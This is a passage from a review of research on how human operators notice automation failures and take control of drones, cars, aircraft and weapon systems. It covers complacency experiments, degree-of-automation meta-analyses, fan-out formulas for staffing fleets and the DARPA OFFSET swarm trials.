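Cummings's examples are two airline accidents from 2009. The captain of US Airways flight 1549 lost both engines near New York, judged that he could not rely on reaching an airport, and landed on the Hudson River. The computers helped by trimming the aircraft and calculating its best gliding speed. On Air France flight 447, ice caused the airspeed sensors to give false readings. The crew could not work out what was happening, and the plane crashed. In her view, they had never gained the knowledge or expertise the situation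 required. She considers a pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a failure less expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same number of hours.

That claim is plausible, but two accidents cannot establish it, because someone who already knows the outcome can easily attribute it to the crew's expertise or lack of it. A fair test would first measure pilots' experience with varied failures, then check whether it predicts how well they handle a new one.

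Her account of what machines can do is badly out of date. In 2014 she cited a reported breakthrough in which a program recognised cats in images with 15.8% accuracy, and she placed knowledge-based reasoning beyond computers "for now". AI systems can now solve many problems that nobody programmed them to solve. Her account of what people can do also needs adjusting for drones. The captain over New York could look out of the window and feel the aircraft move, but a remote operator sees only what the drone's sensors send. If those sensors are wrong, the operator starts with the same false information as the machine and needs another source to check it against to have an advantage.

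### Failures that combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that the problem lies in the system rather than in the operator's skill or attention. In a complex system, two or more small failures can interact in ways that no designer, procedure or training course anticipated. If the system is also "tightly coupled", with little slack or time between steps, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because the system makes them inevitable, although they are rare.

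Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four failures interacted there. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced indications that were correct but misleading. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as they were trained to do, and this made matters worse. More than half of the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

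Someone who has not settled on an explanation may notice what the crew has missed, which is a reason to have a second person on call. But the newcomer at Three Mile Island arrived two hours into the accident, and operators of most weapons would not have that much time.

According to Perrow, fast-spreading failures call for central control and preset responses, but people close to the equipment need freedom to work out an unexpected interaction. He doubts that an organisation can fully provide both. In *Normal Accidents*, he argues that adding warnings and safety devices may not help, because they make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

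Perrow's theory covers only some accidents. He attributes Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to large, avoidable mistakes, and says that ordinary component failures are far more common than the accidents his theory describes. Researchers in a rival school, high reliability theory, emphasise training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons, and found that Perrow's fit better.

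### Room to stretch

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, assumes that every system has limits because resources are finite and conditions change. A brittle system collapses at those limits, but a resilient one can stretch by drawing on new resources, methods or priorities, an ability Woods calls graceful extensibility. Hospital emergency departments do this when a disaster brings in more patients than they can normally treat.

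Stretching to handle a surprise requires spare capacity. Suppose an operator supervises eight drones that each need six minutes of attention an hour. That leaves twelve minutes, so the operator can handle a surprise that needs ten minutes but not one that needs fifteen. Woods uses the term "saturation" for the point at which no capacity is left. An operator near saturation can look competent until a surprise comes, because the routine work still gets done.

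People can also fail to adapt when they have time to spare. Woods describes groups that work against each other by pursuing separate goals, and organisations that keep using an old approach after the evidence no longer supports it. The Reaper crew of July 2022 did something similar on a smaller scale when they kept believing that a dead engine was running.

Woods's broadest claim, that all systems have limits, is hard to dispute and therefore hard to test. His evidence comes mostly from case studies. His claim about saturation is more useful because researchers can test it by adding work until an operator has no time left and seeing whether performance declines slowly or collapses.

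### The case for the operator

These theories could all be too pessimistic, because they draw heavily on failures. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's criticism to her own field. It argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to be controlled through training, procedures and automation, yet few of those measures would work if people did not adapt them to circumstances. Woods partly agrees. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, he finds that systems are more brittle than their owners realise but fail less often than their design would suggest, because people compensate for the weaknesses.

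Airline flying provides the best evidence for this view. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, studied 14 accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. They concluded that pilots adapt to varying conditions every day, recognise when to depart from a checklist, and can solve new problems by trial and error. One of the 14 was United Airlines flight 232, which lost all hydraulic power to its flight controls in 1989. The crew had no procedure for this, but with help from an instructor travelling as a passenger, they steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived the crash landing.

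That shows people can intervene competently in an unforeseen event, but not how often they can, since Sarter and colleagues chose accidents in which the crew had saved lives. Airline pilots also have a colleague beside them and can feel the aircraft respond. The crew of flight 232 had about 45 minutes to experiment.

*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) reports Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of a less selective set of cases, 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Flight crews were central to resolving the automation's misbehaviour, usually by changing which automated functions were in use. But the automation sometimes counteracted their efforts or hid another system's fault, and the pace of events limited what they could do.

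As defenders of operators point out, accident files omit successful interventions, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Twenty failures would mean a 98% success rate in 1,000 attempts but only 20% in 25. Most of the unrecorded successes were probably routine, though, so they are not evidence that operators can handle unforeseen situations.

Defenders also argue that better machines will leave fewer unforeseen events. Woods says he has heard versions of this argument since 1987, and that each new advance was supposed to end brittleness. The U.S. Air Force report predicts that the need for intervention will decline but not disappear, because more complex hardware and software can fail in more ways and an enemy will seek out situations the designers never considered.

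Better machines can still reduce total harm. Suppose 500 operators have the workload in the earlier example. With the unreliable machine, they face 5,000 failures a year, and if they mishandle 5%, they mishandle 250. With the reliable machine, they face only 50, so they would do less harm even if they mishandled every one. But suppose those 50 are the unforeseen events that were always there, and engineers have eliminated only the familiar failures. If practised operators used to mishandle 25 of the 50 and unpractised operators mishandle 35, people have become worse at the task they are there for. If an army then buys a hundred times as many of the reliable machines and hires operators to match, there will again be 5,000 failures a year, all handled by unpractised operators.

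### Training for what nobody has foreseen

Instructors cannot design an exercise around a fault that nobody has imagined, and a simulator can reproduce only behaviour that its programmers understand. Bainbridge therefore proposed teaching general strategies, using rare events known only to the trainer. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions do not cover a situation.

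In practice this means training on varied hard cases instead of repeating the same drills. Rather than spend 20 sessions on the engine-failure checklist, a crew might spend them on 20 different problems, including false displays, two faults at once and a checklist that does not fit. That crew would learn to check one instrument against another, to test an explanation before acting on it, and to put the aircraft somewhere safe while they think. Cummings's account of expertise supports this approach, and so does the practice of some internet companies. Woods describes how these companies accept small failures even during important periods and study each one without assigning blame, so that they build skills for the next failure, which they expect to be different.

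None of this measures how well such skills transfer to an unfamiliar fault in a weapon. Internet engineers can also often restore a failed service, while a weapon's operator cannot undo a strike. Drills are still useful in fast failures, for which Bainbridge recommends heavily practised responses to "buy time". A sensible programme would probably drill the few actions that keep a vehicle safe for the next minute and use varied cases to teach what to do after that.

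Long familiarity with one system might help too. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) compares operators of autonomous weapons to mahouts, the handlers who lived with war elephants and knew their habits. At Megara in 266 BC, the defenders set pigs on fire and drove them at the besiegers' elephants, which panicked and fled. The besieging commander later housed his elephants with pigs, but this prepared them only for a threat he had already met. In 1023, saboteurs drugged another army's elephants, and the handlers regained enough control to lead them out of the camp. The second story supports the case for dedicated handlers, but it is only an analogy, and a mahout, unlike a remote operator, was close enough to see and touch the animal.

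### Predictions that evidence can test

The theories agree that operators will sometimes fail. They differ on when, and on what would help.

| Question | Where the theories differ | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Does recent practice protect an operator who has been watching passively? | Largely, if lost skill is the main cause, as Bainbridge's account of practice suggests; only partly, on Endsley's account | Experiments that compare skilled people who were controlling a machine with equally skilled people who were watching it |
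| Do better displays solve the problem? | Mostly, if poor interfaces are the cause; Perrow would expect combined failures to mislead crews anyway | Experiments that change the display and keep the fault the same |
| Do varied cases prepare people better than drills? | Cummings would expect a clear benefit; Perrow would expect little when failures interact quickly | Simulator trials with a fault that neither group has practised |
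| Does performance collapse when an operator runs out of spare time? | Woods predicts a collapse; a theory based only on skill predicts no such threshold | Trials that add vehicles or tasks until the operator is overloaded |
| Do training and learning from mistakes keep reducing accidents? | High reliability theorists expect them to; Perrow expects a remainder of combined failures | Accident records for one type of system over many years |

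## Experiments on noticing failures and taking over control

The simplest way to test these predictions is to give one person one automated system, make the system fail and measure how the person responds. Psychologists have run such experiments for more than 30 years, mostly with students and drivers, and occasionally with airline pilots or nuclear plant crews. In many of them, people missed failures and took over badly after watching the system for a while. Researchers still disagree about whether trained professionals have the same problem in realistic conditions.

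### Failures that people miss

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple desktop flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

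After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability caught about a third of its misses, compared with about four-fifths for participants whose routine's reliability kept changing. Constant reliability seems to have made people stop checking, even when the routine was consistently poor.

When participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. Monitoring alone therefore did not cause people to miss failures, at least over half an hour. People with several tasks shifted their attention away from the one that seemed not to need it. This is worrying for weapons operators, who usually have to deal with a radio, a map and a commander as well as the machine.

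People also accept wrong answers from a machine. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a US Army review, describes an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which participants supervised a simulated system with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. The aid improved their diagnoses and their performance on a second task. But when its diagnosis was wrong, about half of the participants followed it.

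An aid like this can reduce total errors and still make people worse in the cases where they are needed. Suppose people working alone misdiagnose 80 of 1,000 faults. With an aid that misdiagnoses 40, they follow half of its wrong diagnoses and make no other mistakes, so total errors fall from 80 to 20. But all 20 are among the 40 faults the aid got wrong, which are likely to include unforeseen events. If those 40 faults were of ordinary difficulty, unaided people would have misdiagnosed only about three of them.

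### How much the machine does

Endsley and Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995. Their participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. They varied how much control the participants kept, and then the program failed. Participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was passive processing of information. An experiment is too short for lost practice to explain much.

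In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber compared several ways of dividing a simulated control task between a computer and 30 participants. Participants recovered less well from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the actions. But they had better situation awareness when the computer chose between options, possibly because this left them more attention for everything else.

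In 2014 Onnasch and three colleagues pooled the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. A higher degree of automation ("DOA") means that the machine does more of a task, or takes over later stages of it, such as choosing an action rather than just gathering information. The more automated systems gave better results while they worked and worse results when they failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

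The meta-analysis measured this with Kendall's tau, which shows how consistently two rankings agree. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Four degrees of automation can be compared in six pairs. If the more automated system gives worse results in five pairs and better results in one, τ = (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. τ is +1 when more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 when it always went with a lower one.

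| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down completely | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures do not measure how much worse people became. The analysts ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so a delay of half a second and a delay of a minute could produce the same τ. The averages also combine conflicting results. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, two found that it rose with automation and four found no effect.

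The analysts found a much sharper trade-off when automation chose the action as well as analysing information. Across six experiments that compared systems with and without this added role, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. But only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and two of the analysts had worked on both. The evidence for a boundary between analysing information and choosing the action is therefore thin, though the boundary is plausible and supports designs in which the operator chooses the target.

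### Whether professionals differ

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of the four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. In another, the degree of automation had no measured effect on air traffic controllers. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the pattern may hold for simple tasks that students learn in a few hours, but doubt that it predicts what happens in complex workplaces.

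Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report an experiment with licensed nuclear crews in a full plant simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using procedure software that came in four versions, from manual to highly automated. A valve failed during each scenario. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse, and their measured situation awareness improved.

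Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a fair test, mainly because a valve in the plant failed, not the software that helped manage the plant. More help with a problem should not make people worse at solving it. A direct test would have had the software recommend a wrong step or stop working.

They also criticise the measure of awareness. Crews rated how important various plant readings were, which an operator could do from general knowledge without knowing whether a valve was open or shut. The crews themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, which supported the lumberjack effect. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the two halves of the trade-off.

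There were also only eight crews. Suppose more automation really makes three crews in four slower. A simple test that counts the slower crews would reach the usual standard of statistical significance only if all eight were slower (seven gives p = 0.07), which would happen just 10% of the time (0.75⁸). Jamieson and Skraaning's analysis was more sensitive because it also used the size of the differences, but a sample of eight can still easily miss a real effect.

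Skraaning and Jamieson defended the study in a later exchange with 15 groups of commentators. They point out that nobody has properly validated any measure of situation awareness for this kind of work, so critics could make the same complaint about almost any study. They also think researchers define automation failure too narrowly. In many accidents the automation worked as designed, but a sensor gave it false information.

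Neither side has shown what trained crews do when the automation misleads them. The nuclear study is evidence that skilled teams don't always lose track of events as automation increases. But its crews worked through a procedure together, which kept them involved, and they met a similar fault in each scenario, so the later faults probably didn't surprise them much. A lone drone operator who has watched an uneventful flight for three hours is in a different position, closer to that of the people in the 1993 experiment.

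### Taking over an automated car

Far more data on taking over control comes from cars than from any weapon. In a typical experiment, a driver sits in a simulator while the car steers and controls its speed. The car then signals the driver to take over, often because there is an obstacle ahead, and researchers time the response.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control. The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but results varied widely. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only on a display. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

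The effect of urgency suggests that some slow drivers could have responded faster but saw no need to. The effect of earlier takeovers is more relevant to unforeseen events, because an operator facing something new has only a first attempt. When a study averages five takeovers per driver, four of them follow recent practice.

Average takeover times don't show the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation by two of the same researchers, add that individual drivers could take much longer than the average and that collisions involve these outliers. They also stress that the meta-analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well.

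A driver can grip the wheel within a second and still not know why they need to take over. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s signals the driver to take over when a stationary lorry is 180 m ahead. The driver takes the wheel after 2.7 s, when the lorry is 99 m away. Hard braking at 8 m/s² needs about 56 m, so the driver has 43 m, or 1.4 s, to see the lorry, understand it isn't moving and decide to brake. A driver who spends that time looking at the dashboard will hit the lorry. One who swerves at once may hit a car in the next lane. A driver who takes the wheel after 4.5 s and brakes immediately still hits the lorry at about 48 km/h.

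A driver who grips the wheel has noticed the request, but may not have understood the situation or chosen a suitable action. The Reaper pilot also acted during a go-around, but wrongly pulled the throttle to idle.

Liang (2025), a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, notes that drivers with more time available generally take over more slowly but perform better, presumably because they use the time to look around. A designer who judges an interface only by response time could therefore favour one that rushes people into the wrong action.

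These tests are easier than most unforeseen events because the car detects its own limits and issues a takeover request, so the driver knows when to start looking for a problem. When automation fails without warning, drivers can need 40 seconds or more to take over. Far fewer experiments cover these silent failures, although a weapon that misidentifies a target with high confidence would fail in this way.

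Drivers do not always disengage while the car drives itself. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies found drivers glanced away from the road much more often under partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

### Familiar emergencies at unfamiliar moments

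Most of the people in these experiments had no training for emergencies, but airline pilots do. In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested how well pilots apply that training when an emergency surprises them. They put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them emergencies that crews practise regularly: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff. Some emergencies were presented the way the pilots knew from training, and others came when the pilots had no reason to expect them.

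The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to emergencies in their familiar form. When the same kinds of emergency came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots. They had just shown that they had the necessary skills, but they now lacked the cue they normally used to decide which skill to apply.

This result makes any certificate that a crew earns in a scheduled test weaker evidence of competence. If pilots know that an engine failure is coming on the third takeoff, the test does not measure whether they would recognise one. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the demonstration before a weapon is fielded can be a scheduled test like this. The experiment also gives a rough lower limit on how difficult unforeseen events are, because pilots who struggle to recognise an emergency they have practised will probably struggle more with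 one that nobody has described to them.

In 2018, Landman and colleagues tested whether varied, unpredictable training would help pilots handle surprises. Twenty airline pilots practised handling control problems in a simulator of an aircraft type largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised with varied problems that came unpredictably, while the other ten practised the same responses in a predictable, unvarying way. All 20 then had to apply what they had learned in a surprise scenario they had not practised.

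The pilots with varied training did better in the surprise scenario. The two groups performed about equally in the control tests, which did not depend on surprise, so better general flying skill probably does not explain the benefit. This is the most direct evidence that practice can prepare people for a new event, and it fits Cummings's view that expertise comes from varied experience.

However, the researchers designed the test scenario so that the pilots could solve it with principles from their training, even though they had never practised it. An unforeseen event in combat may need a principle that no instructor taught. The groups were also small, and the pilots took the test soon after practising, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would last through months of quiet duty. The result still justifies spending some simulator time on varied and unannounced problems, because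 the comparison group had practised the same responses and did worse.

### Decisions about weapons and drones

Few published experiments involve military decisions, and the largest used members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn, two political scientists, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for a study published in 2024. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from an AI system and others from a human analyst, and they could change their answers.

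People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as more or less competent.

The study suggests that a short introductory course could move military operators from suspicion to excessive trust. It cannot show this directly, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Participants also answered the survey at home, without fatigue, a commander or the risk of killing an ally. Even so, the study's size and range of countries make it useful evidence that automation bias can affect a decision to treat an aircraft as hostile.

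Time pressure probably makes such errors worse. Chen and colleagues report a study by Mosier and colleagues in which airline pilots made faster but less accurate decisions when short of time. The pilots did not use all the available information and tended to rely on the most prominent signs. That shortcut often works for familiar problems, but in an unforeseen event the most prominent sign may be misleading.

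#### Drone pilots who intervened successfully

Accident files leave out interventions that don't end in a crash. *Avoiding automation surprise*, a 2025 British study by Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, examined such cases through interviews with nine pilots of medium and large drones, five of them serving in the Royal Air Force. The pilots averaged 527 hours on these aircraft. Each described one real occasion when they decided to step in and one when the system prompted them to.

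In three of the nine cases where the pilot took the initiative, the aircraft had a developing fault that the system had not yet reported. Pilots often noticed trouble because the aircraft did something unexpected, such as descending when it should have stayed level. This is encouraging evidence about unforeseen events, because people can do it without a predefined alarm. But the pilot must correctly expect what the aircraft should do. Several pilots said they lacked knowledge of how their automation worked, and one explained that speed and height holds can "catch you out" by doing the opposite of what the pilot asked.

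The same pilot described an urge to take control until it became clear what the aircraft was doing. Some pilots who had previously flown crewed aircraft said they did not trust the drone to keep flying by itself when a fault appeared. Taking over unnecessarily can also cause an accident. Most experiments include a real failure, and researchers score only whether the participant responds to it, so they rarely count unnecessary takeovers.

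The interviews also help explain why drone pilots notice some problems late: nearly everything they know about the aircraft comes through a screen. Some had worked as safety pilots near the aircraft and said hearing the engine helped them detect and understand faults. False or out-of-date sensor readings were hard to spot, and four of the nine system-prompted cases involved failures of the sensors that measure airspeed and altitude.

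These accounts come from nine people who chose which events to describe and relied on memory, with no comparison group. They show that people do intervene competently in ordinary drone operations, but not what share of attempts succeed. Designers had also planned for most of the events, such as bad weather, a failed generator or a lost link.

### Remedies with measured effects

Several experiments support keeping the operator active. One of the few to involve a weapon is *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), which compared manual control with two levels of automation. At the partial level, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task at this level than under full automation. Some automation also helped with steering, which was least accurate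 under manual control.

The study's recommendation that pilots keep control of weapon release therefore rests on performance and doesn't depend on legal or moral arguments. However, the study measured how quickly pilots responded, not whether they would reject a wrong target. If the computer has already found and identified the target, a pilot who keeps the final decision may simply approve it, as half the participants in Manzey's experiment did with the faulty diagnosis.

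Training has had mixed results. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome it and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Telling operators to stay alert is therefore unlikely to help much, but letting them experience failures during training seems to work better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that participants who had met failures of a diagnostic aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

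This fits the result from 1993 that people monitor better when a machine's reliability keeps changing. A trainer can insert artificial faults to keep operators alert without making the weapon itself less reliable. Airport security does something similar by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images that screeners check. A false target on a live weapons display would be dangerous, so the military would probably have to limit this method to simulators or to faults that cannot lead to an attack.

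The driving studies support alerts that people can hear or feel more clearly than any other change to the interface. The drone pilots' comments suggest that sound could also help by letting an operator hear an engine change before any reading crosses a limit. Grindley and colleagues found no published test of this for drones. In other flying experiments, sound helped pilots without visual cues hold their speed, height and bank angle, but less well than a normal display would have.

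Many researchers favour "transparent" displays, which show the automation's goals, reasoning and uncertainty. Reviews of experiments have found that such displays can improve situation awareness and recovery from failures. Skraaning and Jamieson have called for less enthusiasm and consider the term vague. These displays are also little help when the automation is acting on a false sensor reading, because the explanation will be based on the same reading.

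### What scripted failures leave out

Experimenters use a narrow range of failures. Skraaning and Jamieson describe Kanaan and Donmez's review of 164 studies of automated driving. The reviewers could match 93 failure events to categories of automation failure. Only two studies used what Skraaning and Jamieson call a systemic failure, in which the parts of a system interact badly or a sensor gives the automation false information. The Reaper crew that had a false engine display in July 2022 faced something close to this. Perrow's theory also concerns failures that interact, so the driving studies hardly test it.

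Laboratory results probably overstate how well people notice a failure after an automated system has worked reliably for months. People often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, but most experiments present several failures in one session. Participants also know they are in an experiment, and many will guess that something will go wrong.

Other features of laboratory experiments make people look worse than they are. Loft, a psychologist whom Skraaning and Jamieson quote, admits that participants in most studies, including his own, face random failures, so they can learn how often the automation fails but not when or why. In the aviation and defence settings he has observed, failures depend on conditions, and experienced people learn to predict when they will have to step in. A drone pilot may know, for example, that one sensor becomes unreliable in icing cloud and watch it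 closely there.

That knowledge helps with weaknesses operators have already met. In an unforeseen event they have no such pattern to rely on, and may be nearly as unprepared as a student facing a random failure. Skraaning and Jamieson are now testing nuclear operators on systemic failures in realistic simulators, which should show whether professional experience still helps when the automation is using false information.

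## One operator for many vehicles: trials and deployed fleets

Armed forces and taxi companies want each operator to supervise many vehicles, mainly because people cost more than software. Engineers can estimate fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can manage at once, reasonably well for ordinary conditions, in which vehicles need help one at a time. Unforeseen events are harder to staff for because the vehicles in a fleet usually share the same software, weather and communications network, so many of them can need help at the same time.

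### The fan-out formula

The basic formula uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before it stops performing acceptably. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance.

Suppose the operator has just finished helping one vehicle, which will now run for NT without attention. During that time the operator can help NT/IT other vehicles before the first one needs attention again. Counting the first vehicle as well gives

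fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

If a drone can run for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. Six drones at 2 minutes each fill the whole 12-minute cycle, so the operator is always busy, and the formula works only if the drones need help in perfect rotation. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, the operator in the example could manage four drones.

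Interaction time also changes with the size of the fleet. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking which robot needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. Checking takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations are more varied. A designer who measures interaction time with two vehicles and uses it to plan for twenty will probably overestimate how many vehicles one operator can control.

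Neglect time is just as hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first tried letting simulated robots run until they got stuck, but this gave much longer times than in actual use. Users redirected robots early when they saw them heading for dead ends, and they often gave a robot short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate the time a robot can cope alone from the time its operator thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage.

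### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell changed the formula to include the time a vehicle waits for help (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

A vehicle can wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. If a drone in the example waits one minute for the first reason and two for the second, the fan-out falls from 6 to 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3.

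To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine of them officers or officer trainees, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves, while the participants changed routes and schedules and decided on attacks. Each group of three used a different version of the planning software. The simplest version was a table of times. The most automated one armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the participant vetoed this within 30 seconds, so the participant was on the loop.

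In the harder of two missions, including the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one person can control) by 36% with the most automated software and by up to 67% with other versions. Unnoticed problems accounted for 72% of the waiting time in the harder mission and 63% in the easier one. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only if the participant was doing nothing else at the time, so these participants were free to help but did not realise a drone needed it.

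One version of the software was meant to prevent overload by warning participants about busy periods ahead and recommending schedule changes, but it made overload worse. People who used it became fixated on perfecting the schedule, lost track of the drones and struggled to manage even four.

With only three people per version, the percentages are rough. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the waits in seconds do not apply to real missions. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on fan-out, and an operator would be able to handle fewer vehicles competently in an unforeseen event.

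### How many drones people have managed

Published estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle depend heavily on what the operator has to do. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work by Cummings and her colleagues in which one person could control four or five highly automated vehicles, or supervise up to 12. The figure of 12 comes from an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain on redirecting missiles in flight. Chen and colleagues give the limit in the same experiment as 16. It may be that people handled 12 missiles well and 16 was the first number they did not. Participants were short of time, and often redirected a missile that was good enough for a target when a better one was available.

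Porat and colleagues ran studies with experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. Five reservists began by checking each aircraft's health readings against a paper list, which took about five minutes per aircraft. With better displays and moderate automation, an operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 aircraft. But when operators also had to manage each aircraft's mission and camera, the limit was three.

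The researchers then compared one operator with a team controlling the same number of aircraft. Teams generally did better, but a single operator had an advantage when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped, because a team had to spend time coordinating. Porat and colleagues came to think it was more useful to work out how to divide missions among several operators than to find the most aircraft one person could manage.

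One operator seems able to control far fewer ground robots. Scholtz concluded in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* that one operator could control two. She based this on how long operators took to regain awareness of the situation and to intervene when robots drove across desert and woodland.

Supervising aircraft is a different job from actively controlling them, and an operator may have to switch from one to the other without warning. If four of the 15 aircraft an operator is supervising need active control at the same time, the operator is past the limit of three that Porat and colleagues found.

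### Setting crew size by what could go wrong

Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied robots at disaster sites, approached the problem from the other direction. They wanted to know how many people it takes to keep the team, bystanders and robots safe while a robot does a job that is new to everyone. Their rule is usually written as

people = vehicles + payloads + 1.

Each vehicle has one operator, each payload, such as a camera, has another, and one more person monitors safety for the whole group. A single drone with a camera therefore needs three people, and eight such drones need 17. Under the fan-out formula, one or two operators would control all eight drones.

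The rule is a starting point, and a team can combine roles once it has shown that one person can safely do both. That depends largely on what each role requires someone to look at. For example, a pilot who also does the structural engineer's job will sometimes be studying a crack in a wall when the drone drifts towards power lines.

Applying Murphy and Burke's rule literally to a large fleet would remove most of the reason for having one. The rule also came from small teams working in rubble, where robots often got stuck and needed close attention. But its central assumption, that the task is new, also holds for an unforeseen event. Fan-out is a reasonable basis for staffing an ordinary hour, while the rule gives a better idea of how many people the fleet might suddenly need.

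### The DARPA swarm trials

The strongest evidence that one person can command a large group of military robots comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its last field exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one of the two competing teams and concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

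The team used small quadcopters and wheeled robots that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. The commander worked in a building without a view of the vehicles, wearing a virtual reality headset that showed a 3D model of the town. To search a building, the commander selected it and chose a tactic. Software then picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares choosing a tactic this way to a quarterback choosing a play.

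Preset behaviours handled most individual losses. A drone disabled by a simulated enemy flew back to the launch area, and a disabled ground robot drove to a simulated medic if the swarm had found one. Drones also returned when their batteries ran low. The commander could therefore lose many vehicles without dealing with each one.

The figure of 100 needs qualification. On 16 November, with one person in command, the team set out 91 real vehicles and deployed 74 of them. The commander's total later reached 103 different vehicles, but about 30 of them were simulated. The largest shift, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area, had two commanders.

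#### Workload

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. About 3% of the 12,181 estimates were above their threshold for overload. An eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so they estimated visual workload from an older model of one person supervising one drone instead of measuring it. This is a serious gap because the job consists mainly of watching a display.

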